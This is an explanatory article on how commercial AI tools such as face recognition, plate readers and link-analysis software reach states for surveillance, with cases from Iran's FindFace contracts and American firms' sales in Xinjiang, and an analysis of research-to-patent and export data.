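# How commercial AI tools become instruments of state surveillance and coercion across borders

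## What these tools are and how they pass from companies to states

Police forces and security services in many countries trace and punish people using technology that companies developed for other customers. Social networks use face recognition to tag friends in photographs, traffic authorities use number-plate readers to issue fines, and advertisers buy phone location data to target adverts. States have used all three for surveillance. Repurposing means that a state takes a product a company built or sold for something else and uses it for surveillance or coercion. The product often crosses a border on its way to the state, and its maker may never deal with the police force that uses it.

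In Iran, for example, a road camera photographs a car and its number plate, and the owner receives a text message threatening to confiscate the car because a passenger's hair was uncovered. Amnesty International (2024) found that the police had ordered hundreds of thousands of confiscations since April 2023, some of them over passengers as young as nine, based on camera pictures or on plates that plain-clothes agents reported through a police app. Karimi and Lister (2026) reported in August, in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, that enforcement had since become openly disputed inside Iran.

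### Perception, profiling and identification

That sequence needs two kinds of tool. A perception tool turns images or sound into records. For example, a camera with plate-reading software records a plate, a place and a time. A profiling tool combines records to describe a person. A plate alone doesn't identify anyone, so the threat becomes possible only when the police can link the plate to the vehicle registry and to a phone number.

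The link to the vehicle registry matters more than the camera, because once it exists, a passer-by with a phone can replace the camera. The Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns* reports that UN investigators obtained the Iranian police app, Nazer, and found that a member of the public could enter a number plate by hand and trigger an immediate text to the registered owner. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2024) includes testimony from a woman who had received eleven such messages. The authorities attributed the orders to CCTV pictures, but she kept seeing people in the street noting down plates.

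Face software can do three jobs. Detection finds a face in a picture and marks where it is. Verification compares that face with one stored picture to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, which engineers call one-to-many, compares one face with every face in a database to find out who the person is. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, separates verification from identification in much the same way. It adds a category of "remote" identification, which works without the person's active involvement and typically at a distance. The European Commission gives the example of a face-recognition camera at a stadium gate that checks visitors against a blacklist, which does not count as remote because the visitors have to step in front of it.

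Verification and identification can run on the same matching software, which converts each face to a string of numbers and measures how close two strings are. To move from verification to identification, an operator mainly has to supply more stored faces. A company that sells identity checks to banks has therefore already built much of an identification system, and most states already hold a large collection of faces in their passport and identity-card photographs.

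False matches also increase with the size of the database. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A bank customer will almost never notice, but a search that compares one face with 50 million identity photographs will return about 50 strangers on average.

Products like these are dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or technologies with both civilian and military or security uses. The EU summary on EUR-Lex defines them by civil and military use and adds that they can also serve intelligence and law enforcement. Export law may control such items, but most states have been unwilling to apply export controls to face recognition and other tools of overt surveillance, as Bromley and Maletta (2025) note in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a paper for the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI.

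### The chain from research to coercion

Up to seven steps separate a published method from a person's arrest. Real cases often skip some, and one company can carry out several.

| Step | What passes on | What the supplier can know |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Published methods, code, trained people | Likely kinds of use, but no customer |
| Product | Working software or a device | The uses it advertises and tests for |
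| Vendor | Licence, hardware, updates, training | The buyer named in the contract and that buyer's public record |
| Reseller or integrator | A combined system, installation, local know-how | Usually the final customer; the original vendor may know only the reseller |
| End user | Search requests, watchlists | Actual use, if the supplier hosts or maintains the system |
| Link to a state database | Names, addresses, phone numbers, travel records | Whoever builds the connection knows; the original vendor often does not |
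| Coercive act | A fine, a travel ban, a detention | What victims, journalists and leaked files reveal afterwards |

An integrator (fourth row) is a company that combines other firms' cameras, software and databases into a working system. The end user is the body that operates the product, and it may not be the buyer named in the contract.

The share of computer-vision research linked to surveillance depends on how one counts. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 by task and estimated that under 10 per cent concerned visual surveillance. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced papers from the field's leading conference to the patents that cited them. Of the 2010s papers cited in any patent, 79 per cent were cited in at least one surveillance patent, up from 50 per cent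 for the 1990s.

These figures are compatible. Kalluri and colleagues left out papers that no patent cited, and they classed a patent as surveillance if it contained certain indicator words. That test is generous, and many patents never become products. CSET found that the most common research tasks were general-purpose ones that could improve performance in many applications. Surveillance products probably draw heavily on work that the researchers would not have classed as surveillance. Research is therefore a poor place to intervene, because restrictions would also affect medical imaging and factory inspection. Kalluri and colleagues would dispute part of this. They read 100 papers and 100 patents closely, found that 68 per cent extracted data about human bodies or body parts, and stress that these uses were stated in the documents themselves. But their category includes counting shoppers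 as well as tracking suspects.

CSET calls photo tagging a "benign" use of face recognition. The word describes only a product's original purpose, and even that needs checking. Kalluri and colleagues point out that computer vision has roots in military target-finding. Some vendors also courted the police from early on. The best evidence for this is Kang (2025), *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation that drew on leaked emails, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. In August 2009, weeks after deadly riots in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region in China's far west, IBM cited the riots in a pamphlet and offered Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". In 2019 Dell's official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, promoted an AI laptop with "all-race recognition".

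Under the AI Act, a product's intended purpose includes the uses its provider states in promotional and sales materials. The Act came later and covers the EU market, but by its definition IBM was selling for public-order policing, so "repurposing" is at best a loose description of such a sale. IBM called its past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and told Kang that any abuse of older systems today would be entirely outside its control.

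Vendors can learn a good deal about a buyer before signing a contract. The US State Department's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019), which covers plate readers and face recognition by name, advised sellers to examine the particular agency as well as the country. It told them to consider whether the agency had used technology against journalists or minorities, how close it was to the security services, and whether a distributor could divert the product. One warning sign in the draft is that the stated end user is probably not the only one. The US State Department (2020) kept the final version voluntary.

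Vendors sometimes publicly disclose who uses their products and for what. Nvidia wrote on WeChat in 2022 that two Chinese surveillance firms used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by their walk. The company told Kang that those relationships have ended.

Evidence of misuse tends to improve further down the chain, as the vendor's control over the product weakens. By the time newspapers report detentions, the software may be running on the police's own machines. Revocability, the vendor's ability to end a customer's use after the sale, then becomes important. The US State Department draft recommended building it in before the sale. A vendor can keep the software on its own computers and let customers send in queries, or issue licence keys that expire unless renewed. Refusing updates and support is less effective, because the installed copy keeps working.

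### Four routes

A product or its capabilities can reach a state through direct sale, resale by intermediaries, copying by a former partner, or access to data or a hosted service, which requires no export of equipment. Kang documents all four routes in China, and one Shanghai company, Landasoft, accounts for three of them.

In a direct sale, the vendor contracts with the police or with a body that supplies them. Dell and the cloud-software company VMware sold software and storage this way in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022, when the abuses there were already widely known. The customer's name is on the contract, so the vendor can hardly claim it didn't know who was buying. Vendors usually defend these sales as legal. Dell, for example, says it adheres to export-control policies.

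Resale puts another company between the vendor and the police. In 2011 IBM bought i2, a link-analysis program that merges records and displays the connections between people, phones, vehicles and events. IBM licensed Landasoft to sell i2 to Chinese police. Leaked emails and marketing posts show that Chinese agents sold the program to the Ministry of State Security and to police forces, including some in Xinjiang. IBM says it has no record of any i2 sale to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. Both accounts could be accurate, since a reseller's customers may not appear in the vendor's records. Resale is therefore hard to control, because the product can reach a user that a check should have caught even when the contract is lawful and the vendor's records show no problem.

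Copying starts from a legitimate partnership. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. By April 2015 Landasoft was showing its own program, similar to IBM's i2, at an exposition in Xinjiang, and that autumn it signed contracts with the region's police. A Landasoft project manager wrote in an email, "The platform is developed based on i2." Ending the partnership stopped future deliveries, but Landasoft's staff kept what they had learned from years of selling i2. Licensing offices don't see this kind of transfer because nothing new leaves the vendor's country.

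Hosted services need no shipment either. In 2018 Landasoft registered accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power over the internet, as it sought to expand its cloud offerings to police clients. Amazon says Landasoft used its services briefly and very little, and not for the software behind the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft says Landasoft signed up through a self-service portal that has since been retired, and that any data it left has been deleted. Self-service sign-up may mean that no employee reviews a customer before the service starts. The provider can close an account at any time, but a seller has no such control over a server already installed in a police station. A data provider can stop future deliveries of phone-location records, but the buyer keeps the files already delivered.

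### When a step is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain where a few parties can refuse or revoke access and the buyer has no close substitute. In practice four conditions have to hold at once:

1. There are few suppliers, so that a handful of refusals is enough.
2. The end use is visible when the supplier, or a licensing authority, makes its decision.
3. The supplier has the power to refuse the sale or to revoke access later.
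4. The buyer cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere, or build it.

Engineers told Kang that the authorities in Xinjiang favoured Chinese hardware for police databases but could not replace server, database and cloud software from Oracle, Microsoft and VMware, because of its performance and its compatibility with the American-built systems already in place. Hospitals can use the same database software as police, so a maker can identify the end use only if the contract reveals it. Software installed on a customer's machines is also hard to withdraw. The installed systems need maintenance, which would give the makers some leverage, but third parties often hold the maintenance contracts.

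IBM could refuse to sell i2, and says it has barred sales to police in Tibet and Xinjiang since 2015, but by then Landasoft had its own version that could replace it. Cloud providers could not see enough of how customers used their accounts, and a customer Amazon turned away could have tried another provider.

Restricting supply looks more promising for spyware and other covert surveillance tools, since most states cannot make their own and rely entirely on private suppliers. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 manufacturers of these tools in 31 states, just over half of them in Europe, and call production highly concentrated. The concentration is by country, so it helps licensing authorities more than it would help any single company that refused to sell. The 43 states that have committed to using export controls against abusive transfers are home to 68 per cent of the manufacturers, which leaves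 about 60 companies elsewhere.

Chokepoints also disappear once buyers can make the technology themselves. Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability had been close to zero. A refusal to sell in those years would have set the buyer back. The flow of American technology did not slow considerably until 2019, after outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. Chinese companies have since built on the technology they bought and in some cases replaced it, and China now sells surveillance technology to Iran and Russia.

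## Face recognition: from research papers and a phone app to Iran's security services

Iran has bought surveillance technology from Russia as well as China. In August 2019 the Russian company NtechLab gave an Iranian start-up the right to install its face-recognition software, FindFace. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalists' group Forbidden Stories, revealed the deal from leaked contracts. Three years before the deal, FindFace was a phone app for finding strangers on social media. By 2022 Iranian resellers had licensed it to a university, a city government and suppliers of the security services. No public evidence yet ties a FindFace match to a particular arrest in Iran.

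### From a picture to a name

Identification software works in four steps. It detects the faces in a picture and crops each one, usually rotating and resizing it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then converts each face into a vector, the string of numbers mentioned earlier, which is usually a few hundred numbers long. Next, the software compares this vector with those of all the faces in a database. Finally, it reports every stored face that scores above a similarity threshold, along with any name or record the operator has attached to it.

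Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce vectors close together and pictures of different people produce vectors far apart. Faces are compared only by the distance between their vectors, and no single number in a vector stands for the width of a nose or the colour of the eyes.

Vectors take little space to store and little computing power to compare. A vector of 512 four-byte numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so the vectors for 100 million people need roughly 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

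The operator chooses the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator is looking for, especially in blurred or badly lit pictures. Some systems return the closest few candidates whatever their scores, so a search for somebody who isn't in the database still produces a list of people who look similar.

The false match rate is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison. When the person in the picture is not in the database, the average number of wrong results is:

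expected false matches = number of stored faces × false match rate

At the earlier illustrative rate of one in a million, a search through 100 million faces returns 100 strangers on average. A watchlist of 10,000 faces returns an average of one stranger per hundred searches.

A live camera runs a new search for everyone who walks past, so the watchlist is less safe than it looks. If 50,000 passengers go through a station in a day, the same watchlist produces about 500 false alerts. If a dozen wanted people also pass through, nearly all the alerts are wrong. The operator could cut the false alerts to about five a day by raising the threshold until the false match rate falls to one in 100 million, but the system would then miss more of the dozen wanted people.

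Actual error rates also vary with the picture and the person. In The Insider's *Investigation finds Iran secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition system FindFace*, specialists warn that low-quality images cause mistakes and could expose innocent people to persecution. In the United States, Kalluri and colleagues found that face recognition had led to at least four wrongful arrests by 2023, all of Black men.

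NtechLab's promotional document, which Abdelilah and Métézeau reviewed, advertised a search of 500 million faces in under a second with "98% probability". The percentage probably describes how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. It doesn't give the false match rate. If that rate were one in a million, a search of 500 million faces would return about 500 false matches.

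A phone app and a police watchlist can share all of this code because the network doesn't have to be retrained for each new person. A social app searches profile pictures, while a police force loads pictures of wanted people. Because the customer supplies the faces, the developer can't tell from the software itself what a customer will do with it. A false match that leads to an awkward message in an app can lead to a detention at a police station.

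### How much research ends up in surveillance patents

Kalluri and colleagues studied more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, published between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They took the links between papers and patents from an existing citation database. A manual check found that over 99 per cent of the listed links were real and that the database had caught 78 per cent of those that existed. Nature published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. The Nature Asia press notice (2025) led with the main result of the 2023 version, that the number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose about five-fold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

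Most of that rise comes from the growth of patenting as a whole. In the 2023 version, patents cited 664 of the conference's papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s, or 3.5 times as many. If the surveillance share had stayed at 50 per cent, the count would have grown by the same factor, but the share rose to 79 per cent and the count grew by a factor of roughly 5.5. The number of papers cited only in other kinds of patent grew much more slowly, from about 330 to about 490.

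The result depends heavily on what counts as surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering, extracting or attending to data that can be connected to other people. They use a list of 57 indicator words, and a patent needs to contain only one of them to count. Some, such as "license plate" and "facial recognition", are hard to dispute, but the list also includes "hand", "man", "office", "street", "purchase" and "recommend". A patent for a robot gripper could qualify because it contains the word "hand", and so could a patent that uses the phrase "on the other hand".

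Kalluri and colleagues tested the list by reading ten randomly chosen patents for each word and dropping unreliable words, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Ten patents are enough to catch a word that usually misleads, but are more likely to miss one that misleads only occasionally. With 57 words and patents that run to dozens of pages, those occasional errors add up.

Counting papers rather than patents also raises the figure. A paper qualifies if any patent citing it contains a listed word, so a paper cited by many patents is more likely to qualify. Counting patents gives a lower share, about half (a little over 11,000 of roughly 23,000).

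Kalluri and colleagues argue that the true extent is probably greater than their figures show, partly because they could search only the abstracts of some patents and partly because researchers in the field obscure their work on people by calling them "objects". One paper they read claims to improve object classification and never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure lists "person" and "people" among the classes in tiny type. Myra Cheng, a co-author, makes the same complaint in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* and calls the usage dehumanising.

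The hand-coded sample is more reliable than the word count. Only 1 per cent of the papers and patents that the team read closely dealt exclusively with non-human data, which is good evidence that the field concentrates on people. The sample is much weaker evidence about states, because the coding also covers shops and carmakers.

For anyone hoping to intervene at this stage, the spread of the research matters more than the total, because published research with so many suppliers can't serve as a chokepoint. In 74 per cent of institutions and 83 per cent of countries with at least ten papers that fed into patents, most of those papers fed into surveillance patents, as the study defines them. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the study's authors works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the largest producers, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom as the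 leading countries.

### Datasets, publication and patents as controls

Developers need many photographs of the same people to train a face network, so the owner of a large collection has some power over who can build one. Kalluri and colleagues point out that researchers assembled most vision datasets without asking the people in them or letting them opt out. An owner who insisted on consent, or who licensed a collection only for medical or academic work, could have slowed some companies. This control is weak, though, because withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads but doesn't recall old copies or undo training already done with them. A company with access to social-media profiles can also assemble its own collection, and FindFace searched such profile photos.

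Researchers could instead decline to do the work. Abeba Birhane, one of the study's authors, suggests in Trinity College Dublin's announcement that they exercise conscientious objection, protest collectively and cancel surveillance projects. Conference organisers could add a review of likely uses, but reviewers would struggle with papers that mention only "objects". Publication rules would also miss much of the activity, because the research literature excludes classified work and unpublished industry research, as CSET notes. If every university had refused to publish on faces after 2010, NtechLab might have needed longer to build FindFace, but it's hard to see how that would have stopped a company with its own engineers.

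Patent examiners read each application before granting a right, but *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (Wernick, 2023) concludes that in most cases they shouldn't refuse surveillance inventions. The European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality. The European Patent Office's guidelines reserve the bar for "rare and extreme cases" and state that possible abuse isn't enough if an invention also has acceptable uses, and face recognition has many. Wernick would still have examiners consider refusing inventions that deliberately target an ethnic group for policing.

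Some scholars want a broader test. Justine Pila, for example, has proposed that patent offices assess the risks of emerging technologies and consult people beyond the usual parties to a dispute. Wernick answers that an examiner sees one component at a time, years before anyone combines it with cameras and databases, and can't predict the result. Companies facing refusal might also keep their methods as trade secrets.

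A more basic problem with refusing a patent is that it leaves everyone free to use the invention, since a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. An owner who cared about misuse could choose licensees carefully. Wernick mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who sought a patent on the atomic bomb to keep others from building it.

Patents are more useful as a source of information. Researchers have used them to work out how large surveillance platforms fit together, and the surveillance-research company IPVM found Chinese face-recognition patents that explicitly singled out Uyghurs. After the publicity, the applicants amended one patent and withdrew two, but this doesn't show whether they changed the software. Wernick suggests that patent offices could pass worrying applications to an agency with power over the technology's use, which seems to suit examiners' expertise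 better.

### FindFace before Iran

NtechLab, founded in 2015, became known for the accuracy of its face recognition. Biometric Update's *Iran's authorities using NtechLab's live facial recognition to crush dissent* reports that the company ranked over the years among the leaders in evaluations by NIST, the US standards agency that tests face-recognition algorithms. A public ranking lets a distant buyer compare a small Russian firm with the largest American ones. NIST could have declined to test NtechLab, but the company would still have had its software and would have lost only some advertising.

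NtechLab released FindFace to the public in 2016 as an app that matched a photograph of a stranger to that person's social-media profile, supposedly so that the two could get in touch. People quickly used it to harass Russian sex workers. By the time NtechLab signed a contract with an Iranian partner, it had had three years to see how identifying people from photographs could enable abuse.

NtechLab also sold the matching engine to other companies through an API, which lets their programs send in pictures and receive matches. Integrators have built it into smart glasses and into security cameras at Indian railway stations. The Russian authorities used FindFace at the 2018 football World Cup in Russia, which Abdelilah and Métézeau describe as an international showcase for Russian video surveillance. They also trace NtechLab's links to Rostec, the state defence corporation. Russian police and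 security services adopted the software, and the authorities used it to track independent journalists and supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The EU imposed sanctions over this in 2023, almost four years after the Iranian contract.

"Repurposing" describes the move from the social app to police cameras better than it describes the sale to Iran, because by 2019 NtechLab was openly selling surveillance and its Iranian partner bought the product for that purpose. The company already had many customers by then, and it kept adding more. In 2022 Business Insider reported that it had more than 1,100 clients in over 60 countries, including Western companies and government agencies. NtechLab's website now claims 400 major customers in 34 countries and doesn't list Iran among those countries.

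### The Iranian contracts

NtechLab's chief executive signed the August 2019 document, which authorised Rasad Intelligent Technologies, or Rasadco, to act as a "systems integration partner". Rasadco would fit FindFace into other people's camera systems and sell the result. A larger firm, Kama, later absorbed Rasadco. According to information that Abdelilah and Métézeau consulted, the head of Kama belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that led the suppression of recent protests.

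The date of the takeover is unclear. Abdelilah and Métézeau place it in 2021, but the earliest Kama licence they describe dates from November 2020. The Public's *Iran acquired facial recognition technology through a Russian company* puts it in 2019. The two firms may have worked together before they merged.

On 3 November 2020 Kama licensed FindFace to BPO, an electronics and IT supplier that Abdelilah and Métézeau identify as a shell company for confidential state purchases. BPO paid 4 billion rials, which the two convert to about €80,000. The licence had no time limit and let BPO search recorded pictures and video against 100 million faces, enough to cover Iran's population of about 90 million, in under three seconds.

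A second contract, from August 2021, covered live identification. The buyers paid nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000) to run FindFace on 200 cameras, again with no end date and no limit on the number of faces. The system could store 300 million "events", each a single detection of a face. If each camera captured 10,000 faces a day, the storage would fill in about five months. The contract carries the stamps of BPO and a company called Samaneh Gostar Amin, with the same signature on both. Samaneh Gostar Amin held shares in a subsidiary of Zaeem Technology Development, which supplied IT services to the Revolutionary Guards, the Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Intelligence.

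Other buyers were less secretive. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran signed two contracts in 2020 for "surveillance" and wrote that it was "delighted" with the service. The city government of Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, paid 3 billion rials (about €65,000) for an unlimited licence.

These are low prices for a state. The live system cost about €900 per camera, and probably even less, because the conversions work out to around 50,000 rials to the euro. That is close to Iran's official exchange rate, but the rial was worth several times less on the open market in those years. The buyer's budget is no obstacle, so a supplier that refuses to sell has to do so on principle or because of the law.

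The contracts also left little opportunity to reconsider, because a licence of unlimited duration never comes up for renewal. NtechLab's known contract was with Rasadco, and it is unclear from the published documents how much NtechLab learned about the buyers after Rasadco. None of the companies or agencies involved answered the journalists' questions.

FindFace has a function that NtechLab calls "interaction tracking", which the Iranian version kept. Starting from a single face on a metro platform, an operator can use it to list dozens of people connected with that person. The published accounts don't explain the method in detail, but the natural one is to search the stored events for faces that repeatedly appear near the target at the same place and time. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who read the documents, calls the result a "social map" and says it can include number plates.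 Someone who has never attended a protest can appear on the map by travelling with a friend who has. One false match also brings in a whole set of wrong companions.

Searching recorded video matters at least as much as monitoring live cameras. Police can collect footage from the street and social media during a protest, identify people afterwards, and arrest them once the streets are quiet. In Fatemi's view, this spares the authorities from deploying officers in the crowd. The delay also gives operators time to check doubtful matches, though nothing requires them to.

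### Purchase, installation and proven use

In December 2025, three months before the contracts became public, researchers at Holistic Resilience's PRISM project, who study Iranian surveillance closely, were much more sceptical. *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) judged that Iran's capabilities "remain largely aspirational". It found face recognition only in limited pilots, in places such as metro stations and shopping centres, with no national integration. It considered officials' claims about cameras that recognise and fine unveiled women to be mostly propaganda. During the 2025 dress-code campaign, the authorities identified people through number plates, phone data and civil registries, without needing face scans.

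The contracts contradict part of this assessment, because they show that Iranian buyers had one of the better algorithms in the world from 2020. Holistic Resilience assumed that Iran lacked access to advanced algorithms and was trying to develop its own, and it never mentions FindFace or NtechLab. An Iranian with inside knowledge of the sector, whom Abdelilah and Métézeau call Ali, told them that domestic products couldn't handle moving faces on a live stream.

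Holistic Resilience's report of persistent trouble linking cameras to the national identity databases holds up better. An algorithm can't name anyone until an operator loads photographs with names attached. A licence for 100 million faces sets the maximum but doesn't show how many have been loaded. The 200 live cameras would cover a few dozen metro stations at most. The two accounts can both be true if Iran owned good software but ran it in separate local systems.

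The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a purchase, an installation and a proven use each need their own evidence.

| Buyer or site | Evidence of purchase | Evidence of installation | Evidence that it identified someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | Contracts from 2020 and 2021 | An internal Kama document confirms use by two security agencies | No public case |
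| Sharif University | Two contracts from 2020 | The university's praise for the service | No public case |
| Mashhad | Contract with the city | A journalist's 2023 photograph of a metro control screen, maker unknown | No public case |
| Tehran metro | No public contract | Promotional videos from 2021 | The footage shows faces with estimated age and sex, but no names |
| Amirkabir University, Tehran | No public contract | UN investigators cite reports of new software at the gate in April 2024, maker unknown | No public case |

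Signed contracts from a leak of Russian and Iranian company records are strong evidence of the purchase. The product was probably installed at several sites. The best single piece of evidence is the Kama document, although it is the seller's own paperwork and could overstate how much customers use the product.

One of the Tehran videos shows passengers passing through the turnstiles at a metro station while the software circles each face in green and lists an estimated age, sex and emotion, and whether the person wears glasses or a mask. Detecting faces and estimating these traits are early steps in face recognition. The footage was meant for Kama's potential customers, so it shows that somebody ran FindFace on pictures from a real station but doesn't establish that the station used it day to day.

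The use of FindFace is hardest to establish for the protests that began in December 2025 and peaked in January 2026. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January, and the blackout lasted 88 days, so very little documentation got out. Abdelilah and Métézeau say they could not verify that the system was used during the crackdown. Fatemi told them, "I assume that it was operational during this period," reasoning that in an emergency of this scale, a government using every resource it had would presumably have used this one. That is a reasonable guess, but it is unverified.

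Later accounts state the claim more firmly. Ruban (2026), in *Iran acquired Russian facial recognition software to use during protests*, writes that Iran bought the system and "used it to identify protesters". Biometric Update's headline says the authorities are using it to crush dissent, but the article says that they have access to it. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, considers it "very likely" that the authorities used FindFace in the crackdown, but its evidence for this is the Forbidden Stories investigation, so it doesn't count as a second source. It also says FindFace has operated in Iran since August 2019, but that is when NtechLab signed up its partner. The same assessment notes a "notable absence" of newly documented AI deployments in the repression of the protests.

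Proof would be a log of searches, a court file that cites a face match, or testimony from an operator. The cases described so far don't meet that standard. A man named Mansur told Abdelilah and Métézeau that a bank's camera filmed him handing out leaflets in support of the Woman, Life, Freedom movement, which began in 2022. Security forces obtained the footage, traced his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti, and went to her school to arrest her. She was seriously injured while intelligence officers were pursuing her and lives with neurological damage. The camera clearly helped security forces find her, but Mansur's account doesn't establish whether software matched the face or an officer or informant recognised it.

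Protesters have had to decide whether to go out without knowing how much the cameras can do. The government announced in 2022 that it would use face recognition in public places. In videos from the recent protests, people cover their faces with scarves and surgical masks, and one man climbs a pole to smash a camera while the crowd cheers. If Holistic Resilience is right that officials exaggerate the cameras' abilities, the exaggeration may itself keep some people at home.

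## Who exports face recognition and who buys it

If NtechLab had refused to deal with Iran, Iranian integrators could have approached sellers in dozens of other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, counts 1,636 international sales of face recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from sellers in 36 countries to buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215. These figures come from the April 2025 draft; other versions of the paper give different counts.

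They conclude that China is unusually strong in face recognition, that its exports go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and that those governments buy more of it in years of unrest. The evidence for China's strength as an exporter is much better than the evidence that purchases rise with unrest.

### Counting the deals

Customs statistics have no code for AI, so the economists worked from company announcements and news reports. They started with the bibliography of *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think-tank. A program read its 1,300 sources and extracted each deal's exporting country, importing country, company and year. Research assistants checked the output and confirmed 313 deals. The economists then ran the same procedure on more than 15,000 web pages and news items about the companies in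 Feldstein's report, and on 2,878 surveillance-AI companies from a financial database. As a test, they read all 206 items about Google that the program had rejected and found two deals it had missed.

This dataset includes only publicised sales, so it omits secret contracts such as NtechLab's in Iran. Beraja and colleagues point out that companies do issue press releases about sales to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. American companies may, however, be less willing than Chinese companies to announce such sales. The results for China barely changed when Beraja and colleagues excluded all American exports. That check can't account for unannounced American sales, so the finding that US exports don't favour autocracies is less secure than the results for China.

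The category is also loosely defined. It includes sales to private buyers, because many of them work as government subcontractors. One example, an Israeli sale headlined "Digital Intelligence is Helping Brazil's Federal Police", sounds more like investigation software than face recognition. Each deal counts the same whatever its size, and the economists could find a contract value for only about 5 per cent of deals.

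### China's lead

China exports a great deal of almost everything, so a long list of customers for surveillance AI wouldn't by itself show a special strength. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared AI with other "frontier" technologies, using trade categories linked to robotics, genomics, drones and similar fields. For each pair of countries and each technology, they recorded whether any trade took place. They then calculated, after allowing for the size of both economies and the distance between them:

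China's advantage = China's lead over other exporters in AI − China's lead over other exporters in other frontier technologies

A "lead" here is a difference in the probability of selling to a given country. The result is 47 percentage points. The comparison combines customs records, which cover most shipments, with AI data that depend on sales being publicized. The trade categories are also broad enough to include steam turbines. But these problems affect every exporter, so they would create a Chinese lead only if Chinese companies announced a much larger share of their sales than others did.

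China's lead over the United States is smaller. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies sold to 83 and American companies to 57. By the same calculation, the US figure is more than ten points below China's but higher than any other country's.

### The tilt towards autocracies

The economists class a country as an autocracy or weak democracy if it scores below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. They are richer and buy more of most technologies. After adjusting for wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies are about four percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given country, but roughly as likely to import surveillance AI.

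The table gives the main estimates. Each range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If a range includes zero, chance could plausibly explain the result.

| Comparison | Estimate (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| China's export advantage in surveillance AI | 47.4 | 42 to 53 |
| Tilt of Chinese AI exports towards autocracies and weak democracies | 22.2 | 2 to 42 |
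| The same tilt in US AI exports | −1.5 | −17 to 14 |
| Rise in the chance of a Chinese deal when unrest is one standard deviation higher | 7.3 | −1 to 15 |
| The same rise, allowing for each country's own trend | 9.4 | 0 to 19 |

China's tilt could be anywhere from slight to very large. The difference between China and the United States is more certain. In a single calculation covering both exporters, the gap between their tilts was 32 points, with a range of about 12 to 53.

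American companies did business with these governments even though the US tilt is near zero. The 52 autocracies and weak democracies among the 100 largest economies made about 40 deals with American companies, compared with about 115 with Chinese ones. The data don't count American components inside other countries' systems, such as the database software that Kang found in Chinese policing.

### Purchases in years of unrest

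Beraja and colleagues tracked each autocracy and weak democracy year by year. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, a country was seven to ten percentage points more likely to make a deal for Chinese surveillance AI, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

The same pattern would appear if governments had already been buying more before the protests, so the economists compared purchases in the year before the unrest with purchases a year earlier. Purchases were slightly lower in the earlier year, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that unrest probably causes the imports. The test offers some support for this, but it is limited because it relies on a single earlier year. Annual data also can't show whether a deal came before or after a protest in the same year.

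The measure of unrest is a bigger problem. It counts news reports of 12 kinds of event, including threats, investigations and coercion. One of the economists' examples is a headline about police in Laos arresting eight activists. A government that cracks down therefore raises its unrest score, so imports might be rising with repression as much as with protest.

Other checks make a general trade boom an unlikely explanation. Neither imports of other Chinese frontier technologies nor Chinese investment in infrastructure rose in years of unrest. Imports of Chinese arms followed much the same pattern as AI imports. Mature democracies didn't increase their AI purchases. The economists also report no increase in purchases from the United States, but that estimate is positive and too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one in purchases from China.

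None of this shows that the imports cause repression. Election quality fell further in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a regime's move towards tighter control. They also find a similar, noisier decline when the AI came from the United States. If government surveillance were driving the decline, the link should be strongest for "smart city" deals, where the state is the explicit buyer, but for those deals it is less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero.

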